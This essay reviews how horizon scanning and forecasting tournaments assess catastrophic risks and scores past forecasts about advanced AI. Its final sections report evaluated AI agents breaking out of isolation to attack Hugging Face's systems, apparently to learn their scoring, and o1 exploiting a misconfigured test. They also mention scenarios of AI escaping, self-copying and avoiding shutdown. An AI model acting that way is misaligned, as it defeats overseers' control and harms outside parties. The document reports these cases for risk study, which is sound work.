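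Keeping the devil's advocate secret may help, because the group can mistake the advocate for a sincere dissenter, who would prompt a wider search for information. But the guide cites no test of secret advocates or of diverse panels. Wright and Goodwin wrote in 2009 that researchers had studied devil's advocacy quite extensively, but had measured how valuable people thought it was rather than whether it made forecasts more valid. They called the use of outsiders with contrary views in scenario planning "unstructured and unevaluated". They also knew of no empirical evidence that research between workshops helps, and the "cynics" did something similar when they looked into each issue before the 2020 meeting.

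The theoretical case for diversity is stronger, but it doesn't fully apply to scans. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beat a less diverse group whose members were individually better. That result comes from mathematics and computer simulations in which everyone agrees on how good a solution is once somebody finds it. A scan's participants often disagree about whether an issue matters, so a diverse panel might identify a neglected danger and then vote it off the list.

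Organisers could test devil's advocates within a single scan. With 41 issues to discuss, they could assign a secret advocate to 20 chosen at random and discuss the rest without one. They would soon learn whether advocates change the scores or bring new arguments into the discussion, but it would take years to find out whether the changes were improvements.

### Forecasting questions have the same problem

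Better resolution rules can't stop forecasters from favouring prominent risks, because someone still has to choose the subjects. A public platform needs questions that people want to answer, and a market that charges fees on trades has a reason to offer whatever people want to bet on. Question writers prefer subjects with a clear yes or no, and forecasters who want feedback prefer short deadlines. IARPA chose questions with probabilities between 10% and 90% and deadlines mostly within a year. All these preferences are sensible, but together they keep distant, messy and unpopular subjects off question lists.

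Karin Kuhlemann's distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks, as summarised by the essayist Nathaniel Cooke, helps explain which subjects could get too little attention. She argues that research on global catastrophes concentrates on sexy risks, such as asteroid strikes and hostile AI takeovers, which begin suddenly, involve technology and belong to a recognised discipline. Unsexy risks build up gradually, cross disciplines and come mainly from human behaviour, and people adjust to each small deterioration until it seems normal. Many people would dispute her main example, overpopulation, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

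Kuhlemann's complaint is about scholars, but sudden events do suit forecasting questions that need a clear answer. An asteroid either hits by a given date or doesn't, while a gradual catastrophe may have no clear starting date. Still, some slow risks are very easy to measure, so it is easy to write a good question about the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in 2035. It is harder to write one about how much the warming will weaken governments that then have to deal with a war or a famine.

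The conjunction experiments apply to forecasting questions at least as directly as to scans. The analysts in Istanbul estimated the probability of events with a deadline, and their estimates were much higher when the question included a few extra words about Poland. A platform that asks about "a pandemic caused by an engineered virus stolen from a laboratory" could therefore get an estimate that is too high, even if its forecasters do well on less detailed questions.

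But forecasters can check for this error by adding up their probabilities. If the total for several mutually exclusive routes to a disaster is higher than the probability of the disaster itself, the forecasts are inconsistent, and the organisers can see this before anything happens. Scanners can't use this check because a scan's blended scores don't have to add up to any particular total.

Such checks can't reveal subjects the platform has missed. Someone could instead take a list of risks that the platform's staff didn't help write, such as a government's risk register, and count how many have at least one useful question. They could then check whether the risks with questions also had the most press coverage. A register has its own prominent risks and gaps, so this would give only a rough idea of what the platform had left out.

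### Who decides which risks count?

Cremer and Kemp make a broader criticism of the people who study human extinction and global catastrophe. Both worked in that field when they wrote it, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp, lead author on the 2020 bioengineering scan, at CSER.

Cremer and Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group has defined the field of existential risk to fit its own values. The most influential definitions cover anything that would kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential, and what counts as destroying that potential depends on what someone hopes the future will contain. Under one early definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. They think few people would agree. They add that most of the research takes place in Oxford,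 Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the money comes from a few very rich donors.

They say researchers prioritise speculative risks because it is possible to tell "a seemingly more complete story" about how such a risk would kill everyone. This is close to what one would expect from the experiments. Climate change does its damage through many interacting failures, so its story is less tidy, even though the data are much better. They warn that a field looking for a single hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction.

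This criticism could apply to both horizon scanning and forecasting. A scan's organisers decide what counts as high impact, and whoever pays for a set of forecasting questions can decide which catastrophes it covers. Open Philanthropy, which Cremer and Kemp describe as a major funder of the field, also funded some of Tetlock and Mellers's research. Two lists with the same backers are less independent than they look, although shared funding doesn't show that Open Philanthropy influenced the questions.

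The argument about values matters much less for extinction itself, because Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different moral views want to avoid it. A scan or a question about events that kill a billion people doesn't require anyone to agree on humanity's potential. A weaker reply to the argument is that scholars only explore ideas and don't make policy. Cremer and Kemp answer that the field is deliberately seeking influence and has already shaped a report by the UN Secretary-General.

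Cremer and Kemp prefer better evidence, but a strict demand for data would favour established risks over new ones, because risks with plenty of data are usually ones that people have already experienced or studied for a long time. They accept that some speculation about unseen risks is unavoidable. They wrote in 2021, when researchers had far less evidence about how advanced AI systems behave, so their description of AI risk as speculative needs checking against what has happened since.

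Cremer and Kemp propose bringing a wider range of people into the field and putting its policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies. The democratic case for this is good, since the public would bear the consequences. But it may not make the choice of risks less dependent on salience, because ordinary citizens also follow the news. Cremer and Kemp point out that citizens' assemblies on climate change have called for widespread changes in policy. Climate change was already one of the most prominent risks in the world, however, so this is weak evidence that an assembly would pick out a danger that hardly anyone was discussing.

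## What a probability tells us about a rare, extreme event

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that a pandemic will kill more than a million people next year. A pandemic that killed 1.1 million people and one that killed 100 million would both count as a yes, so a health ministry can't tell from the forecast how high the death toll might be. This matters most for fat-tailed quantities, in which a few extreme cases make up most of the total.

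Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, bases much of his criticism of forecasting tournaments on this problem. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will go up but has bet on it going down. The trader's prediction and bet are consistent. If a share has a 90% chance of rising by $1 and a 10% chance of falling by $20, it will probably rise, but its owner would lose $1.10 on average.

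### The harm above a threshold

The simplest way to turn a forecast into an expected harm is to multiply the threshold by the chance of crossing it. A 1% chance of more than a million deaths would then mean 10,000 expected deaths a year. But this counts only the first million deaths in each pandemic that crosses the threshold. Each further death occurs only if the toll gets that high, so the chances of reaching every higher toll have to be added. If X is the number of deaths and K is the threshold, the expected harm from events above K is

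K·P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx,

where the integral runs from K upwards.

The integral depends on how quickly the probability falls as the toll rises. In a Pareto tail, a common model of fat-tailed quantities, P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a), and a smaller tail index a means a fatter tail. If a is above 1, the integral equals K·P(X > K)/(a − 1), and adding the first term gives K·P(X > K)·a/(a − 1).

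The table applies this to the 1% chance of more than a million deaths.

| Tail index a | Chance of more than 10 million deaths | Total as a multiple of the simple product | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001% | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.03% | 3 | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.08% | 11 | 110,000 |
| 1 or below | 0.1% or more | infinite | infinite |

All four rows have the same 1% forecast. With a Pareto tail, the true total is the same multiple of the simple product however high the threshold is. With a normal distribution, the simple product gets more accurate as the threshold rises. In Taleb's figures, the true total is 36% above the product when the chance of crossing the threshold is 1 in 10, and only 6% above it when the chance is 1 in 10,000.

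The infinite totals can't be literally true of deaths, because a pandemic can't kill more people than there are. Taleb accepts that death tolls have a remote ceiling but thinks it makes little practical difference. With a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, the multiple is finite but still large, ranging from about 10 when a is 1 to about 180 when a is 0.5.

### The argument over COVID-19

The exchange with Tetlock grew out of an argument about the pandemic. Early on, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis complained that governments were making decisions without reliable data. He and his colleagues later compared the risk of death for people under 65 in many badly hit places with the risk of driving to work.

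In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied that car accidents aren't contagious. An outbreak grows by multiplication, so a small error in its estimated growth rate becomes a huge error in the predicted number of cases. For example, 100 cases growing continuously at 10% a day become about 40,000 after 60 days, but at 15% a day they become about 810,000.

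They also argued that past averages predict fat-tailed quantities poorly. If the tail index is 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past cases never converges. If the index is slightly above 1, the average converges extremely slowly. At about 1.13, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations from a normal distribution would. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with an index of 2.5 or below as unforecastable in practice. Pasquale Cirillo, one of the three, repeats this rule in his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field.

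Taleb and his co-authors recommended extreme value theory, in which statisticians use the largest past events to estimate the chance of even larger ones. The Dutch use it to decide how high to build their dykes. Taleb and his co-authors accepted that people can sometimes forecast the chance of crossing a threshold, but considered such probabilities "essentially useless" for managing risk. They described the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks as the "superforecasting" masquerade.

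### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities on questions that would soon resolve, not to measure extreme risks. They thought the two research programmes were complementary, and used signal detection theory to explain why.

In the theory, accuracy is separate from the choice of when to sound the alarm. On this view, forecasting research reduces the number of false alarms for each real threat caught, while Taleb's work might persuade policy-makers to accept more false alarms.

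Tetlock and colleagues draw hypothetical curves to show the trade-off between catching real threats and responding to false alarms. With the best forecasters, a government catches 84% of real threats if it accepts false alarms on 50% of the candidate threats that are not real. If 10 out of 1,000 candidate threats are real, it will catch about 8 of them and respond to 495 false alarms. The table applies other points on the curves to the same 1,000 candidate threats.

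| Real threats caught, out of 10 | False alarms with the best forecasters | False alarms with ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 158 | 307 |
| About 8 | 495 | 663 |
| Nearly 10 | 891 | 950 |

Suppose each response costs $10 million and completely prevents the damage if the threat is real. If a real threat would cause $2 billion of damage, moving from the first row to the second with the best forecasters is worthwhile, because it prevents another $6.8 billion of damage for about $3.4 billion. Moving to the third row isn't, because it costs about $4 billion to prevent another $3 billion of damage. But if each real threat would cause $10 billion of damage, the third row is clearly better.

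The example also shows a limit of better forecasting. When threats are so damaging that the government wants to catch nearly all of them, using the best forecasters prevents only 59 of 950 false alarms. The curves may also overstate the forecasters' skill, because they come from questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measure of skill in signal detection becomes unstable for fat-tailed events, though they mention newer measures designed for rare events.

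### Taleb's rejoinder

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) denied that the two programmes are complementary. Taleb and Tetlock disagreed about what their 2013 paper meant. Tetlock thought they had recognised in it that the programmes were complementary. Taleb thought they had said the opposite, and gave this as his reason for refusing to take part in IARPA's tournament.

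The rejoinder objects to the language of false alarms because it treats a threat as either real or not, although a "war" can kill 200 people or a million. In the example above, catching eight of ten threats would be a poor result if the two missed were by far the largest.

Taleb and his co-authors add that a risk can become less likely and more harmful at the same time. A 2% chance of more than a million deaths from a cause with a tail index of 3 gives 30,000 expected deaths. A 1% chance from a cause with an index of 1.1 gives 110,000, so a ministry that ranked the two by probability would put them in the wrong order.

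They also show that a small error in a probability can correspond to a very large error in the size of the event. Suppose a forecaster wants to find the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, but her estimates of such chances are twice as high as they should be. With a tail index of 3, her answer would be about 26% too high. With an index of 0.5, it would be four times the correct figure. If she is uncertain enough about the probability, the expected value of the corresponding toll can be infinite.

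Taleb and colleagues ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference, and why people who are so good at forecasting aren't rich. Tetlock's side had challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategy, and Taleb and colleagues reply that it is unscientific to draw general conclusions from a single track record. That is reasonable, but the same objection applies to judging forecasters by their wealth.

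### Which claims hold up

Taleb is right that a probability of crossing a threshold doesn't measure expected harm, and that a good Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster understands how bad the worst cases could be. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank catastrophic risks by probability alone.

But the rejoinder's claim that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" about expected harm is too strong, because the probability is one of the factors in the formula. If early warnings raise the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, as in Tetlock's example, the expected harm also rises tenfold, unless there is reason to think the tail has changed. A rise from 15% to 17% increases it by only 13%, less than lowering the tail index from 1.5 to 1.4 would. Whichever is more uncertain, the probability or the tail index, deserves more work.

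Forecasters can also ask about several thresholds, such as one million, 10 million and 100 million deaths, to get a rough picture of the tail. Tetlock and colleagues agree that extreme risks call for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes. But the higher thresholds are the hardest to forecast. In the first table, the multiple is 3 or 11 depending on whether the chance of more than 10 million deaths is 0.03% or 0.08%.

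Extreme value theory doesn't require tournaments, but it does require a record of past extremes. It therefore works well for floods and is useful for natural pandemics, though Taleb and his co-authors warn in the 2020 paper that global travel has made past pandemics an inadequate guide. It is of little use for a technology that has never caused a disaster, unless someone assumes that its disasters will resemble those of another technology. Choosing that other technology is the same problem forecasters face when they choose a base rate.

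Tetlock's argument that precaution involves hidden probabilities also still holds. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some risk claims are "frivolous", and limit their strictest precautions to risks that multiply and threaten whole systems. This rule sensibly excludes car accidents. But before a regulator can apply it to a particular laboratory technique, someone has to judge how plausible it is that the technique could start an epidemic.

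### How long it takes to check

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on extreme events. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions about rare disasters. One always says 1% and the other 0.1%, and the true chance is 1%. A scorekeeper could compare them using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under the first forecast than under the second.

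Each disaster that happens multiplies the ratio by 10, because the first forecaster gave it ten times the probability that the second did. Each one that doesn't happen multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, which slightly favours the second forecaster. On average, a question adds 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014, to the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 20, which is fairly strong evidence, has a logarithm of about 3, so reaching it takes about 210 questions on average.

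The results can also be misleading for a long time. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 disasters forecast will happen, and the record would then favour the wrong forecaster by about 2.5 to 1.

| True chance, stated by the better forecaster | Chance stated by the other forecaster | Questions needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | About 21 |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 210 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | About 2,100 |

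These figures assume the questions are independent. Ten questions about different effects of the same pandemic would provide much less evidence than ten about unrelated disasters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score for extreme risks. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which the calculation already uses, so this wouldn't shorten the wait.

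A better option is to collect evidence from near misses. Beard and colleagues discuss a class of asteroid with a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. There is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century, so a century without an impact is weak evidence about the risk. Astronomers can learn more by counting the asteroids that pass close by. Similarly, biosecurity researchers could count laboratory infections that didn't spread.

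Forecasters who count near misses must still estimate how often one turns into a disaster. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on influenza viruses will start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would then escape, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. With a gap that large, even a few hundred laboratory-years of careful records might rule out one of the estimates.

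### A number for something not on the list

Some researchers have even estimated the chance of a catastrophe that nobody has described. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unforeseen" human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next century (listed in Aird's 2020 database of such estimates). That is about a fifth of his estimate for total existential risk, 1 in 6, and more than 30 times his estimate for nuclear war. Ord warns that his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

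Researchers can calculate an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes without identifying those causes. Aird lists a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that starts from humans having existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. The true risk is therefore almost certainly lower, and this limit covers every natural cause, including those nobody has thought of. However, survival may be weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to do the calculation if humans had died out.

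This calculation doesn't work for new technologies, because humans haven't lived with them for long. Technologies can have dangers nobody expected. Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. But because no unforeseen existential catastrophe has happened, examples like this can't show whether the chance of one is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000.

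Even for named risks, estimates vary enormously. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is also 1 in 30, while James Fodor, replying to him, put it at 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower. Fodor was estimating only extinction, though, and said his own figures shouldn't be taken very seriously. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said of his estimates, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Aird adds that the estimates probably aren't very independent, because many of the people making them had seen one another's figures.

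An estimate for unforeseen risks also depends on how the other categories are defined. Ord gives a separate estimate of 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks, such as nanotechnology. If he had defined that category more broadly, fewer risks would have counted as unforeseen and his estimate for them should have been lower, though the total risk would have been the same.

Forecasters could make such an estimate checkable by publishing the list first and choosing a less extreme outcome, such as a technological cause absent from the list killing more than 100,000 people by 2040. They could also check old lists by counting how many of the worst technological harms of the following decades were missing from them. This would give a rough base rate for surprises, though mostly for ones far smaller than those Ord has in mind.

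Probabilities matter even for unforeseen dangers, because whether these make up a fifth of the total risk or a thousandth should affect how much a government spends on general protection. Taleb would rather do without such numbers, and argued in *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, a statement to the US House of Representatives, that nobody can measure extreme financial risks in advance and that the financial system should be made robust instead.

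### When is a number worth having?

Beard and colleagues graded ten ways of estimating the probability of existential hazards. They judged each method on its rigour, how it handles uncertainty, how easy it is for small research groups to use, and how useful the results are. No method did well on all four. Extrapolating from past data with a simple model, for example, was easy but scored low on the other three.

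Beard and colleagues most harshly criticized how researchers use these methods. About 45% of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Few authors had trained themselves in calibration or stated how uncertain they were, and researchers kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured elicitation of expert opinion, but were less enthusiastic about weighting experts by their past accuracy, because nobody can test an expert on unprecedented events.

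They also describe an unpublished elicitation in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could ever happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and had them consider what properties such a disease would need. After that, they gave useful answers and broadly agreed with one another. One still thought it impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. Prompting the experts to think through a scenario helped them engage with a probability question, though imagining the disease in detail may also have made it seem more likely.

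Beard and colleagues had set out to study only the probability of existential catastrophe and leave severity aside. In a 2020 reply, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) pointed out that the two can't be separated, because the probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises his argument. A researcher who sets the minimum at the collapse of civilisation will get a different figure from one who sets it at human extinction. Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war therefore requires estimating both the chance of war and how bad it would be.

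Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results in the review tended to be the hardest to use. He concluded that researchers shouldn't always try to produce a number. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers also often care less about the final figure than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it.

In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) broadly agreed. They accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but argued that the field could easily improve both. This seems right, because writing down one's reasoning and giving a range instead of a single figure take little extra effort. They also thought that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can involve value judgements, and that whether a probability claim is appropriate depends on its context.

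Baum's advice to quantify a risk only when the answer could affect a decision is sensible, but most actions have a downside. A government choosing between stockpiling vaccines and inspecting laboratories needs at least a rough comparison of the risks. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 10 is good enough if one option looks 1,000 times better than the other, but not if it looks only twice as good.

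## How each approach has done on advanced AI

Advanced AI has developed fast enough to test forecasts made only a few years ago. Since 2022, experts and superforecasters have answered many questions about it that have set deadlines, and some of those questions have resolved. People began writing scenarios and issue lists earlier, but these contain much less that can be scored.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

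The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

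The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

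| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were unrelated, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as one question, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

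Both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate and the climate experts' less accurate.

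Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting no change works well on such questions but gives no warning of the exceptions.

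The check also compared the accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts with their views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results don't show whether the worried or the unworried participants are more credible. This is partly to be expected, because with 38 questions and participants of similar skill, luck would account for much of the difference between their scores. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

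In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for short-run questions that would matter more to this dispute. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. One was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected even one of their best questions to close the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

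### Experts keep expecting slower progress

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. AI systems have since reached several of these forecasts much sooner than the median panellist expected.

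In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

A commenter pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Four earlier systems had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%, so this result alone doesn't show that four years of expected progress happened in a few weeks.

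The panel's forecast about longer tasks is better evidence. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a system can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model from the AI company Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, though that is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours.

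Benjamin Todd, a panel member and co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found much the same pattern elsewhere. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had scored 94% by September.

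Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so they aren't a neutral sample, but he does explain his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% gains only two points, but the odds of solving a problem roughly double, as they do when a score rises from 10% to 20%.

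Mathematics produced the largest surprise. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though Todd warns that formal validation could take several years. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so one early success wouldn't prove the panel wrong. But more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for such a result, so the panel already expected it much sooner than most of the field.

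Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panellists slightly raised their ratings of how important AI would be by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century, is 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

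The organisers also presented one of the LEAP panel's early results incorrectly. They had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but they reported the answers as the probability of each. If every panellist is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer is 25%, although nobody expects "rapid" to be the majority view. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the problem, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting it.

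### What the Malicious Use report named

The best-known issue list about AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published in February 2018 after a workshop in Oxford. It covered attacks that seemed possible within about five years. Some of its warnings correspond closely to later events:

| Warning in 2018 | What has happened since |
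|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to impersonate people and tailor scams to their victims | In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues |
| Attackers automate much of the work of hacking | In 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations |
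| Propagandists fabricate realistic audio and video | In 2024, a faked recording of President Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary |
| Terrorists turn commercial drones and robots into weapons | Armies and armed groups widely use cheap drones to carry explosives, though people still pilot most of them |
| A cleaning robot carries a bomb to a government minister | No publicly known case |

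This is a good record for a list from 2018. But the first three cases came after the five-year period ended, and the report gave no probabilities or thresholds, so nobody can properly calculate its precision or recall.

The scale of the harm is also hard to establish. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but that total includes every kind of online crime. The warning about propaganda seems to have been less accurate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also wrote the 2019 summary of the Good Judgment Project's methods, predicted a surge of AI propaganda in his own scenario and now thinks much less of it happened than he had feared.

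### Scenarios with dates

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) judged that its technical forecasts mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to develop into systems that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then into agents that carry out tasks. He also roughly predicted how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use.

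His political and cultural forecasts did worse. He expected the internet to split into separate ideological versions, such as one for a Christian coalition, but it didn't. He also expected AI persuasion to change people's political views, and says he was "probably just wrong about this".

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a more detailed scenario with dates and figures for quantities such as company revenue and computing power. They later graded it themselves and concluded that the quantities they had forecast for 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd, citing a later update from the same group, puts the pace at 70% to 90%.

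These percentages change the later dates considerably. In the scenario, AI systems outperform the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in early 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would happen between about June 2027 and January 2028.

An average pace can hide errors in opposite directions. According to Todd, the largest AI company in *AI 2027* earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. An average pace also can't account for events that either happen or don't. In the scenario, China brings its AI laboratories and computing power together under central control by mid-2026, but Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

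Todd adds that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median estimate was later. AI could arrive decades later than in the scenario but only a year or two earlier, so they thought progress would probably be slower than the scenario describes. Progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace is therefore roughly what they expected.

Most scenarios can't be graded like this. When planners write four stories by combining two uncertain drivers, whatever happens will resemble one of the four, and the planners don't say which is most likely. *AI 2027* tells one story and attaches numbers to it, which made it less likely to come true as written but lets readers see where it went wrong. A short list of dated predictions achieves much the same thing with less work. The State of AI Report grades its predictions every year, and its *AI predictions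 for 2027* (2026) lists nine new ones.

So far, *AI 2027* has predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than the median expert. This doesn't show that scenarios are the better method, because its writers were also forecasters, and their story relied on the kind of trend extrapolation that had beaten individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. The difference in accuracy may mostly reflect who expected the trend to continue. Readers are also more likely to remember a scenario that did well than the many that didn't, though luck is a less likely explanation when the same writer has two good technical records.

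### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

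Several earlier works had described something similar:

| Earlier work | What it described | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, February 2018 | AI systems automate hacking | People plan the attacks |
| The question chosen by the worried and unworried forecasters | Testers find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | It concerns an ability, not a break-in |
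| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Safety staff find that a system could hack into other servers if it escaped | The story sets this in January 2027, and the system would be trying to survive and spread |
| The expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | The threshold is far higher |

*AI 2027* probably came closest, because it described an AI system breaking into other organisations' computers without a human attacker. The real event happened six months earlier than in the story and had a different motive. The Malicious Use report was about people who deliberately misuse AI, so an attack that no person intended was outside its scope.

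The expert panel answered its question weeks before the break-in. Cyberattacks were among the causes its members mentioned most often, so they had anticipated the general type of danger, but an incident of this size couldn't resolve the question.

In September 2024, OpenAI reported an actual incident that gave a more specific warning than any of these. Its o1 model had been given a security exercise that wasn't working properly, and had used a misconfigured part of the test system to get the answer. The model stayed within OpenAI's infrastructure, but someone looking for signals could have asked what would happen when more capable systems went around a test in the same way with access to the outside world.

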